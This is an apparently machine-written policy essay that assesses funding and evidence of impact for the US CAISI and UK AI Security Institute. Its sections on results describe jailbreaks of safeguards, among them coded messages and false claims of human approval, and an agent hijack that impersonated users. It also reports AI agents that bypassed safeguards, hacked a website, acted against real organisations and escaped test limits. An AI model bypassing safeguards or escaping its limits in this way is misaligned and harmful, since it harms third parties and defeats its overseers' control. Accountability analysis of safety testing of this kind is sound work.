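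The events of 2026 did more damage. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

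That last decision is hard to reconcile with the administration's budget. Its April request to Congress included $5 million for work that the science committee's briefing describes as research and "publishing of evaluations of frontier models", but two months later the administration halted publication. There can be good reasons to keep an assessment secret, since details of a model's weaknesses may help attackers. But the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, so it is unclear whether this was the reason.

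By November the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had also asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings awkward for AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House said only that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on the risks from his council of science advisers, and would keep the United States in the lead.

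Both views could be right. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted their export in 2026, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the tests had little influence on it. A centre closer to the White House might have more influence on such decisions, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its findings, which they cannot check while its reports stay secret.

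### Why the budget has not grown

Party politics explains the turmoil at CAISI better than it explains the budget. The centre got $10 million under a Democratic president and again under a Republican one, and both administrations asked for more. The House committee's vote was unanimous, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million. In February 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced a bill to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that an earlier version cleared a committee in 2024.

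Partisan disagreement did indirectly hold up some funding. Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, had drafted a much larger AI bill that would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, but it would also have overridden many state AI laws. Most Democrats would not accept that, and the whole bill stalled, including the funding.

Public evidence suggests that the AI industry supports more funding for CAISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent House appropriators a letter asking for more funding for NIST and CAISI, and its signatories included the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, as well as AI safety groups. Companies may take a different position in private. They might also support a government-funded testing centre as long as it cannot stop them from releasing a model.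 Industry influence therefore more plausibly explains CAISI's lack of legal powers than its lack of money, although there is no direct evidence that it explains either.

In the accounts of the June committee meeting and the July hearing, nobody argues that CAISI's tests don't work or that the money would do more good elsewhere, though legislators may privately doubt that the centre is useful. Nobody presents evidence that the tests do work, either. The debate was about how much work the centre had been given and how frightening the latest incident was. The committee's briefing for the hearing lists three key questions: one on research priorities, one on national security and "global dominance", and one on the principles of good science. None is about what CAISI had achieved with its first $30 million.

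Hiring is a constraint on CAISI. Kratsios told the committee that the experts it needs can easily earn more at a private company. The House bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift the limit. Removing a director after four days probably made recruitment harder. But Kratsios presented the difficulty of hiring as a reason to provide more money, and some of what CAISI needs, such as computing and outside contracts, doesn't depend on federal hiring. Hiring would be a strong explanation for why CAISI has stayed small if it had left much of its $10 million unspent because it couldn't find people, but no published spending figures show this.

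The remaining explanation, ordinary budget inertia, fits the record best. Under it, a small programme tends to stay small whether or not it is any good. Two of the three most recent budget years, 2025 and the start of 2027, have run on stopgap funding that repeats old figures. Inertia also blocks cuts. For 2026 the administration wanted to cut $150 million from NIST's research and standards work, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, by 57%, but Congress gave it $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported. For 2027 the administration asked for $4 billion for the foundation, and the Senate draft again offers $8.8 billion.

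Inertia only partly explains CAISI's small budget, because the 2026 law was a regular appropriations law and Congress used it to add $663 million of earmarks. Obernolte, Babin and Lofgren spoke for CAISI, but they did so on the science committee, which can authorise spending but cannot provide it. The administration also had other ways to fund CAISI. IFP notes that NIST's leaders have considerable freedom to move money within the research account, and that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off investments. The "up to $10 million" in the report language may have made NIST reluctant to move money to CAISI, but the loan shows that officials could get around a small appropriation when they wanted to.

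Congress's spending decisions in 2027 will be a better test of whether stopgaps and late budgets explain CAISI's small size. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have already joined a new AI safety caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the new Congress passes a regular spending law and still gives CAISI about $10 million, that explanation will be much harder to defend.

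## How do Britain and other governments decide, and what moved their money?

In Britain a handful of ministers decide how much AISI gets. Parliament votes on the government's spending but almost never changes it, so a chancellor who wants to give the institute more can simply announce it. British funding can therefore move much faster than American funding, but ministers also have to convince fewer people that the money does any good.

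### Ministers set budgets, experts pick grants

The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and investment budgets until March 2030. It was the first "zero-based" review in nearly 18 years, which meant departments had to justify all their spending, not just increases. Each department went through its accounts line by line to identify its worst-value spending, and had to find savings of at least 5%.

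A department that wants to start a large programme writes a business case. In it, the department explains the problem, compares several ways of dealing with it, estimates their costs and benefits, and sets out how it would run the one it prefers. Officials make the comparison using the Treasury's Green Book, the companion to its manual on evaluation. Departments can approve smaller programmes themselves but need the Treasury's agreement above a set limit.

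AISI fits this process badly because its main benefit is preventing harm, and nobody has a credible estimate of how much it prevents. It kept nearly the same annual budget after the zero-based review. Perhaps officials examined its work closely and judged it good value, or perhaps nobody wanted to challenge £60 million a year of spending that ministers liked. Either is possible, so the budget decision is only weak evidence that AISI works.

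Ministers have less say over individual research grants. Under the Haldane principle, which is now part of British law, decisions on research projects should follow an assessment of their quality and likely impact. Outside experts review and rank the proposals, while ministers set the total funding and broad aims. *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes this process at UKRI, which assessed 28,866 applications in 2023/24.

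Expert review makes it harder for a minister to favour a particular laboratory, but reviewers judge whether a proposal is promising, not whether the funder's earlier spending achieved anything. UKRI commissions evaluations of programmes worth more than £20 million, and of smaller ones that are especially novel or contentious. However, the National Audit Office found that none of UKRI's formal objectives was specific, measurable or had a deadline, and that new ones would not be ready for the 2025 Spending Review. The Spending Review therefore went ahead without an agreed measure of success for UKRI, which has a budget of £9.6 billion a year. AISI is not unusual in lacking such a measure.

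The Haldane principle does not protect AISI's own budget. Civil Service World described AISI in 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, a government department whose ministers could rename the institute or change its priorities at will.

### From a taskforce to £240 million

AISI started in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying AI was improving faster than even they had expected. The taskforce had been at work for 11 weeks by early September, and Sunak announced the institute in November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

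The institute's founding document called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government acted on warnings, which was reasonable because a new institute has no results to evaluate. Some of the warnings came from the companies the institute would test. These companies had the best information about what was coming and were inviting scrutiny of their own products, but they also got to describe the problem to the prime minister before most other people did.

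After leaving office, Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the driving force behind the Bletchley summit and notes that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. The appointment is not evidence that the prospect of the job influenced him, but it shows how small the circle of people making and receiving these decisions can be.

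The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. The trade body ADS's copy of the announcement, *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), lists the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

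Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" this focus. But he had said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The announcement doesn't cite any results from the institute's first 15 months as a reason for the change. It says a revitalised institute would help the economy by boosting public confidence in AI and getting more people to use it. The new name probably had more to do with making the institute appeal to a government that cared about security and growth.

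If so, it worked fairly well. Four months later AISI got its £240 million as part of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also paid for a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research. Being part of a growth plan gave AISI a powerful protector in the chancellor, who wanted the plan to succeed. But the ministers who funded AISI were also responsible for getting the country to use more AI, so they would not have welcomed a test result that frightened people away from a popular product.

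### What came before the extra £120 million

John Healey, the chancellor, gave AISI its extra £120 million between Spending Reviews, so he did not have to weigh it line by line against the rest of government spending. The next review is due in 2027, he told Parliament in his *Budget 2026 speech* (Healey, 2026).

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. But by October, a few months later, Burnham had given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table and made AI a central theme of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

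The Treasury announced its AI package on 24 October, after two security incidents involving AI. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that 32 British government services went offline for a time.

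The PHP scare came only two days before the announcement, too late to have produced a package of this size. The National Cyber Security Centre had first announced the cyber shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). techUK had already asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and later called the £120 million "a welcome win". The PHP flaws made the announcement look timely and may have had a small effect on it. The incidents of the summer and September had longer to influence the decision, though HM Treasury names none of them in its announcement.

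techUK represents many firms that buy AI or sell services around it, and they gain if somebody competent checks the models, so the industry's support doesn't mean the money was a favour to AI companies. AISI is also easy for the industry to support because, like CAISI, it cannot block a release.

### What ministers gave as reasons

HM Treasury justifies AISI's funding in one sentence, saying it will keep Britain at the forefront of understanding what AI can do and its risks, by testing new systems and developing technical standards. The wider, economic argument for the security spending is that people and businesses will benefit from AI only if infrastructure and public services can withstand attacks, and that investors will be more willing to build in a country that manages the risks.

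Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, made a fuller case on 12 October by comparing AI with the cotton mills of the industrial revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them, so in 1833 it appointed four factory inspectors. Narayan argued that laws need the support of expert institutions, and he presented AISI, with its more than one hundred technical experts, as such an institution.

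This is a good argument for having an institute, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to give it £60 million a year or £100 million. The comparison also overstates AISI's power, because a factory inspector could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI depends on companies agreeing to hand over their models.

Diplomacy may have mattered as much as any of this. Narayan said AISI would take a significant role in shaping international understanding of technical standards, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries after the Budget, as ITPro reported. A government that wants to lead talks on AI next year has a reason to run a respected testing institute, even if companies ignore every flaw it finds.

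Ministers did not publicly cite any evaluation of AISI, and HM Treasury's announcement only describes AISI's work. The same announcement gives figures for AI in the NHS. It reports that AI helps staff to analyse over 210,000 chest X-rays a month, that the number of suspected lung cancers they identify within 24 hours has risen by 11.5%, and that the average wait for a follow-up scan has fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 days. These figures describe changes for patients, though they may not separate the effect of AI from other changes in the hospitals.

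The cyber measures came with slightly more evidence. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilot projects had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and that the government was extending the programme. This is the clearest case in the package of funding following a result. The evidence would be more convincing with an estimate of how many weaknesses were serious and how many the government's own staff would have found anyway.

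Ministers may also have seen evidence that the public hasn't, since some of AISI's work is secret. Parliament had trouble getting even a meeting with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director in September that his committee had asked for one in July and had now received a date when MPs would be away. The committee wanted help with an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so the meeting would not have been a review of AISI's results.

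### Manchester, Edinburgh and Yorkshire

Much of the rest of the October package, which techUK puts at more than £700 million in total, had openly domestic aims. HM Treasury promised benefits "in every postcode", greater control over technology, and help for British firms.

Some of the money went to places with political connections. Manchester, where Burnham was mayor, gets a centre to train government cyber and AI experts. The Treasury described £30 million for local AI partnerships as support for mayors, and techUK says three authorities will share it: West Yorkshire, South Yorkshire, and York and North Yorkshire. Healey's seat is in South Yorkshire. In *John Healey addresses party conference for first time as Chancellor* (Healey, 2026), he introduced himself as a member of the Rawmarsh and Conisbrough party.

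None of this proves favouritism. A training centre in Manchester makes practical sense because GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre, already has an office there. Edinburgh is getting an academy for chip designers and has no obvious link to either man. The Yorkshire money is harder to explain, because the Treasury's announcement gives no reason why those three authorities came first. However, it pays for councils and small businesses to use more AI, and the Treasury listed it under economic growth, so it isn't AI safety funding.

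The support for British companies overlaps more with safety. The Sovereign AI Fund gets £60 million to buy stakes in British AI firms, on top of the £60 million to £80 million for buying their research and development. With the cyber shield's £25 million fund for British innovators and £18 million for the chip academy, the total is £163 million to £183 million, well above AISI's £120 million.

Some of this package could make AI safer. The buying scheme covers security and "assurance", which means independent checks that an AI system does what its maker promises. A young company that sells such checks may need a first large customer, and the government can be one. But techUK, a partner in the government's plan to develop a market for these checks, points out that the plan has no dedicated funding. techUK would like it to have money, but the gap is a good example of how funding the AI industry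 can differ from funding safety, since the package does pay firms to build AI and sell it to the state.

There is also a security argument for building AI at home. Kendall (2026), then technology secretary, warned in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies control 70% of the world's computing power for AI. A few months later the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model, which showed that a British hospital or bank defending its network with an American model could lose access overnight.

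The Sovereign AI money might support a few useful British firms, but it is too small to free the country from American models. techUK calls it modest by global standards, and £60 million would cover about two days of Anthropic's 2025 spending. British suppliers also complain about where the larger sums go. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, told ITPro that public spending on cloud computing has gone to big American companies by default for years.

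The biosecurity laboratory is the hardest part to classify because it will use AI to detect and track biological threats, whether or not AI played a part in them. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the laboratory's remit and operations had yet to emerge. The government therefore announced the £100 million before outsiders could judge what it would buy.

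### Free credits from the companies AISI tests

The model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic could be worth twice what the government is putting into the biosecurity laboratory. HM Treasury presents the credits as a vote of confidence in British leadership. They also create a possible conflict of interest. AISI tests both companies' models, and ministers may soon have to decide how strictly to regulate them, knowing that one of the government's flagship projects depends on the companies' donated credits.

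The credits could also act like a free trial. Scientists who spend years building their tools around two companies' models may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, and the companies could then charge more.

Still, there is a reasonable case for accepting the credits. A laboratory that uses AI against disease needs the best models, and if the government paid for them, public money would go to the same companies. Having two competing suppliers gives the laboratory some protection against either one. The credits go to the laboratory, not AISI, so AISI's testers lose nothing if they annoy a donor. The conflict of interest would be more serious if the laboratory also tested whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models help people make biological weapons. That is possible, since Eastern Eye expects the laboratory to look for risks from more powerful AI systems.

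AISI already depends on these companies for early access to their models, which is more valuable than credits. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when Anthropic withheld its latest model, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. Refusing the credits would not have helped, because the White House had asked for the model to be withheld. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government, according to WAM.

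The credits are probably worth having, provided the government publishes the terms and the companies cannot withdraw the credits because of a bad test result or a new law.

### How AISI chooses its grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 to universities and non-profit organisations worldwide. Applicants sent in an expression of interest, and those AISI shortlisted went on to a second stage. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* set a 12-week deadline for announcing the winners, but the institute's official listing, *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), allowed 12 weeks for shortlisting alone.

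Assessors were to judge proposals on their potential impact and give priority to work that would not happen without the grant. The second criterion is excellent because it means assessors consider whether the grant is needed before any money goes out, which is much cheaper than trying to work that out years later. But every applicant has a reason to say the project depends on the grant. AISI could check by following up the proposals it narrowly rejected. If most went ahead with other funding, the grants are probably adding little.

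The fund's formal objectives are weaker. AISI lists them as stimulating high-quality research in the institute's areas, funding novel projects, and bringing the institute closer to universities. The fund could achieve all of this without making any AI system safer. The government's announcement also promised that the research would increase public trust, which would in turn increase AI use and economic growth. That is a lot to expect from a £5 million fund, and research that uncovers serious problems could rightly reduce trust.

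An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, was open only to British applicants and supported research on how AI might cause failures across society, for example in health care or energy. *AI Safety Institute pledges £8.5 million for research projects* reported that AISI ran the scheme with two parts of UKRI and planned to start with about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. The first round could therefore have cost at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million pledged. The UK government said in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that it would confirm the winners by the end of January 2025, and AISI announced 20 of them on 3 April.

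The Alignment Project is much bigger and more international. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that backs risky research. It offers researchers computing power as well as money. Its first 60 projects would average £450,000 each if they used the whole £27 million, but AISI calls them a first cohort, so the average is probably lower.

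The £27 million project is above the £20 million threshold at which UKRI routinely commissions an evaluation. UKRI's rule does not bind AISI, but copying it would be sensible, especially because companies are among the funders. Those companies know which research they could use, but if they also have a say in which proposals win, the project could shift towards work they would have paid for anyway.

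### Canada, Australia and the pull of national industry

Other governments also fund safety as part of national industrial plans. Canada's 2024 federal budget offered C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power, which covered a strategy for "sovereign" Canadian computing, and C$50 million over five years for a new AI safety institute. The institute's share was about 2%, compared with 12% for AISI in Britain's 2025 settlement.

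In Australia, people who want a bigger institute make an economic argument for it. According to an article in Pearls and Irritations, businesses that test AI systems gather in countries with trusted oversight, and countries that spend early will help write the global rules. The article also argues that a government without its own experts may regulate too harshly out of caution. This argument is the strongest because it holds even if no testing industry comes to Australia. The article's largest number, up to A$115 billion a year by 2030, is an estimate of what AI as a whole could add to the economy, so it doesn't measure what the institute would contribute.

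The article also attributes AISI's early access to new models to its large budget. Money probably helps, since a company gains little from testing by a team that cannot keep up with its models. But a large budget did not guarantee AISI access, so Australia could spend A$100 million a year and still have to wait for the US government's permission.

Reserving safety money for a country's own researchers makes sense when the work is specific to that country. Research on how an AI failure might spread through British hospitals needs people who know those hospitals, and secret work on weapons needs staff with security clearance. Grants to local universities can also train people whom a testing institute may later hire. The case is much weaker for alignment research, because a method for making models follow instructions works equally well wherever its inventor lives. A fund that accepted only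 British proposals would have fewer good ones to choose from. The Alignment Project avoided this by making its first awards in eight countries.

Funding safety research on the condition that it promotes the use of AI is riskier because it rewards findings that reassure people, though it can also bring researchers into contact with hospitals and banks that have real problems to solve. A funder can reduce the risk by promising in advance to publish results that make AI look worse, and by keeping officials whose job is to increase the use of AI out of decisions to renew grants.

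## What is known about whether these programmes work?

There is good evidence that AISI and CAISI find flaws in AI models and that developers fix many of them, but very little evidence of how much safer this makes anyone. Most of the public evidence comes from the institutes or the companies they test, and nobody independent seems to have published an evaluation of either institute.

### 62,000 vulnerabilities

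Beaumont says a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. This is AISI's largest figure, but one of its least informative. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that people made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. The 62,000 is probably the number of successful attempts, about 3.4% of the total, rather than the number of different flaws, so a trick that worked a hundred times would count a hundred times. The exercise also seems to have been a public competition, in which case contestants found most of the vulnerabilities.

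AISI found far fewer flaws while working directly with developers, but that count is more informative. Beaumont puts it at "dozens" for the safeguards that stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons.

Outsiders can check few of the tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). When Raconteur's article appeared, AISI had published detailed results for only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its publications, shows that it has since published results for several more, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The total is still small compared with the more than 30 models it had tested by the end of 2025.

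### Fixes that developers credit to the institutes

Developers' own documents are better evidence because they describe what changed after a report. The main ones are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model.

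| Tester | What it tested | What it found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two new flaws, which together allowed an attack that worked about half the time | Fixed them within one business day |
| AISI | Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | More than a dozen flaws or groups of flaws | Changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its filters |
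| AISI and CAISI | Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, 2024 to 2025 | Several ways past the filters, including coded messages and false claims that a human had approved the content | Patched some weaknesses and redesigned part of the system |
| AISI | GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours | Worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch |

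The clearest case of cause and effect comes from CAISI, the less well funded of the two institutes. ChatGPT Agent uses a computer to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI found that an attacker could, in some circumstances, take control of that computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it got past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent.

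OpenAI fixed the flaws a day after CAISI reported them. The product was already on the market and OpenAI had not known about the flaws, so CAISI almost certainly caused OpenAI to fix them when it did. The impact depends on when someone else would have found them. CAISI spared users a week of exposure if OpenAI's own staff would have found the flaws a week later, and much more harm if a criminal would have found them first.

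AISI very probably led OpenAI to fix specific flaws, since OpenAI made the fixes in response to AISI's reports. But OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards in 2025, which might have found the same flaws.

The GPT-5.6 document is the best evidence of what would have happened without AISI. Four private testing organisations spent over a month attacking the model's safeguards, with much the same inside information as AISI had, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before launch. OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found succeeded 10% of the time at first, and never after further repairs. OpenAI would clearly have tested the model hard without any government's help.

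AISI kept breaking the safeguards, which suggests that it was finding flaws the others had missed. This is only a reasonable guess, because OpenAI does not say how much the findings overlapped. It is less clear how much the repairs helped, because AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. An attacker may have needed only a few more hours to find a new one.

After government testers disguised harmful conversations in a way its filters could not detect, Anthropic changed the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This is probably worth more than a patch, because it may block attacks that nobody has tried yet. But Anthropic thanks AISI and CAISI together for most of its improvements, so it is impossible to tell which institute deserves the credit. NIST cites the same two company articles as evidence that CAISI's work led to improvements, so its citation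 is not independent confirmation.

Both companies have reasons to praise government testers, since praise makes their products look well tested and helps them stay on good terms with people who may regulate them. Their general compliments deserve little weight. The details are more believable because some are embarrassing, such as Anthropic's admission that a false note about human review could get past its filter completely.

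### Did AISI make models harder to break?

The best-known result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a 40-fold rise in the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. The figure, published in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, is based on a comparison of two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a technique that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

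DSIT's press release called this a change "between model generations", which suggests two versions of one product. AISI does not name the models or say that they came from the same company. If they came from different companies, some of the 40-fold difference is due to the company rather than the generation. Differences between companies can be large, and AISI found that even some very recent models were vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks.

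Both tests also concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and very little for open-weight models, whose users can switch off many of the safeguards.

AISI attributes the 40-fold improvement in safeguards to new training methods, extra monitoring and more effort by companies to find and fix jailbreaks. It helped with the work on jailbreaks and tested early versions of Anthropic's monitoring system. But safeguards depend mostly on the developer's own effort, so AISI probably contributed only a little to the improvement.

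Results from 2026 do not continue the series. In the spring, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks followed in the summer. These were cyber safeguards, and for GPT-5.6 AISI could watch the safety monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker cannot do, so the results do not mean that progress stopped.

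In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6, and credited new training techniques. AISI's earlier attacks may have helped OpenAI develop or test those techniques, but OpenAI does not say that they did.

Two data points chosen from two years of testing are not enough to establish a trend. AISI could establish one fairly cheaply by attacking every major new model in the same way, with the same access, and publishing how long each attack took.

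### What governments have learned from AISI

AISI is also meant to inform government decisions, as Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Government funding has produced evidence about what AI systems can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which people without specialist training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions as those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. Their success rate on a set of simplified tasks that an AI system would need to master to copy itself across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60%.

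In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had completed a simulated attack on the computer network of a company doing sensitive commercial research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

AISI informs ministers about these trends, perhaps earlier or more reliably than they would otherwise learn of them. It did not cause any of the trends and does not claim to have. DSIT is fairly careful not to overstate what this information shows, and describes the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk.

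There is plenty of evidence that AISI is close to decision-makers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has run exercises to prepare security officials for new AI capabilities, worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI, and signed an agreement with Australia's institute. Transformer reports that AISI appears to have more influence across government than CAISI and informs regulation.

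But none of these sources names a decision that AISI changed. Britain has no general AI law that AISI's findings could shape, and nobody is required to act on them. A useful record would list what officials planned before they saw a test result and what they did afterwards. The government could keep this record secret and publish only the number of decisions that changed.

AISI's most visible influence on standards is Inspect, a free toolkit it created for running tests on AI models. Governments, companies and universities use it, according to Beaumont. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still complained about differences between how AISI and CAISI test models.

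AISI's testing can also do damage. In August 2026, AISI disclosed an incident in which AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI counts 19 events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and says AISI told it on 3 August about an evaluation that had started on 25 July. AISI has since investigated the models' behaviour and tightened its security. Developers learned something from the incident, but a fair assessment of AISI's impact would count the harm and the lost time against it.

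### CAISI's results are mostly invisible

Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several flaws that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, which would not be surprising given its budget. Or it may have reported its findings privately, or spent its time measuring what the models can do instead of attacking their safeguards.

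AISI's list of publications includes three assessments carried out jointly with CAISI. The first two, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, date from late 2024. The third, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, after the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. In that assessment, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

That helps in judging how worried to be about Chinese AI, but there is no public sign that it changed a decision. Outsiders have some idea of CAISI's role in only one major decision, the export restrictions on Anthropic's models, and its tests seem to have mattered little there.

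CAISI has one very good result, the ChatGPT Agent repair, and deserves a share of the credit for Anthropic's improvements. The public can't tell how useful the rest of its more than 40 evaluations were, because the administration has decided not to release the results. The lack of evidence is therefore not a sign that they failed.

### The grants are too new to judge

The 20 Systemic Safety Grants are 20 months old and the first 60 Alignment Project grants are less than ten months old, which is very little time to do research, publish it and see whether any developer uses it. AISI's list of publications includes no review of what the grant recipients achieved.

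In an earlier project, AISI paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their own work, and Epoch AI published the interviews in 2024. Nobody seems to have traced whether the interviews influenced any policy.

Beaumont mentions that AISI's funding programmes attracted thousands of proposals. This shows that many researchers wanted the money, but not that the money produced anything. AISI could compare its 60 alignment projects with the 60 rejected proposals that came closest to winning, and count how many in each group led to a method that a developer adopted. The comparison would detect only big effects. If around half of the projects succeeded, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between the two groups. Far fewer than half will succeed, and AISI may have to wait years to find out which ones did.

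### Nobody independent has checked

No outside body seems to have published an impact evaluation or audit of AISI or CAISI. The National Audit Office's (2025) overview of DSIT is a guide to the whole department and does not study whether AISI works. Parliament has asked more about events than about results. In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) seeking an update after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits. Byrne's committee was having trouble even arranging a meeting with AISI.

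The available evidence consists of AISI's reviews of its own work, press releases, developers' accounts and journalism. These are enough to show that AISI does competent technical work and that companies respond to it, but none includes an estimate of how much difference AISI has made compared with what would have happened without it.

This looks weak compared with the British government's own rules. DSIT expects programmes to spend 1 to 10% of their budgets on evaluation, which would be £2.4 million to £24 million of AISI's original £240 million. In its February 2025 evaluation strategy, DSIT also promised a steering group to provide outside challenge to the evaluation of every programme that needs Investment Committee approval because its total budget is over £40 million. AISI's budget is six times that amount.

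No evaluation budget or steering group for AISI appears to be public. The steering group rule may not cover AISI, either because AISI already existed when the rule came in or because the Investment Committee never had to approve it. The £27 million Alignment Project is too small to need a steering group, but under the spending guideline its evaluation budget would still be £270,000 to £2.7 million.

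DSIT also committed to registering all its evaluations on the government's Evaluation Registry and publishing the results promptly, so a finished, unclassified evaluation of AISI should be easy to find. An unfinished or classified one may exist.

Responsibility has since become less clear. In July 2026 the government reorganised its departments, and Liam Byrne wrote to the business secretary to ask what the changes meant for the department's duties and budget (Beyond the Vote, 2026). By September Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. One of those departments should clarify whether DSIT's rules still apply to AISI.

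### How good are the excuses?

The three obstacles to evaluation that DSIT's strategy lists affect AISI and its grants differently.

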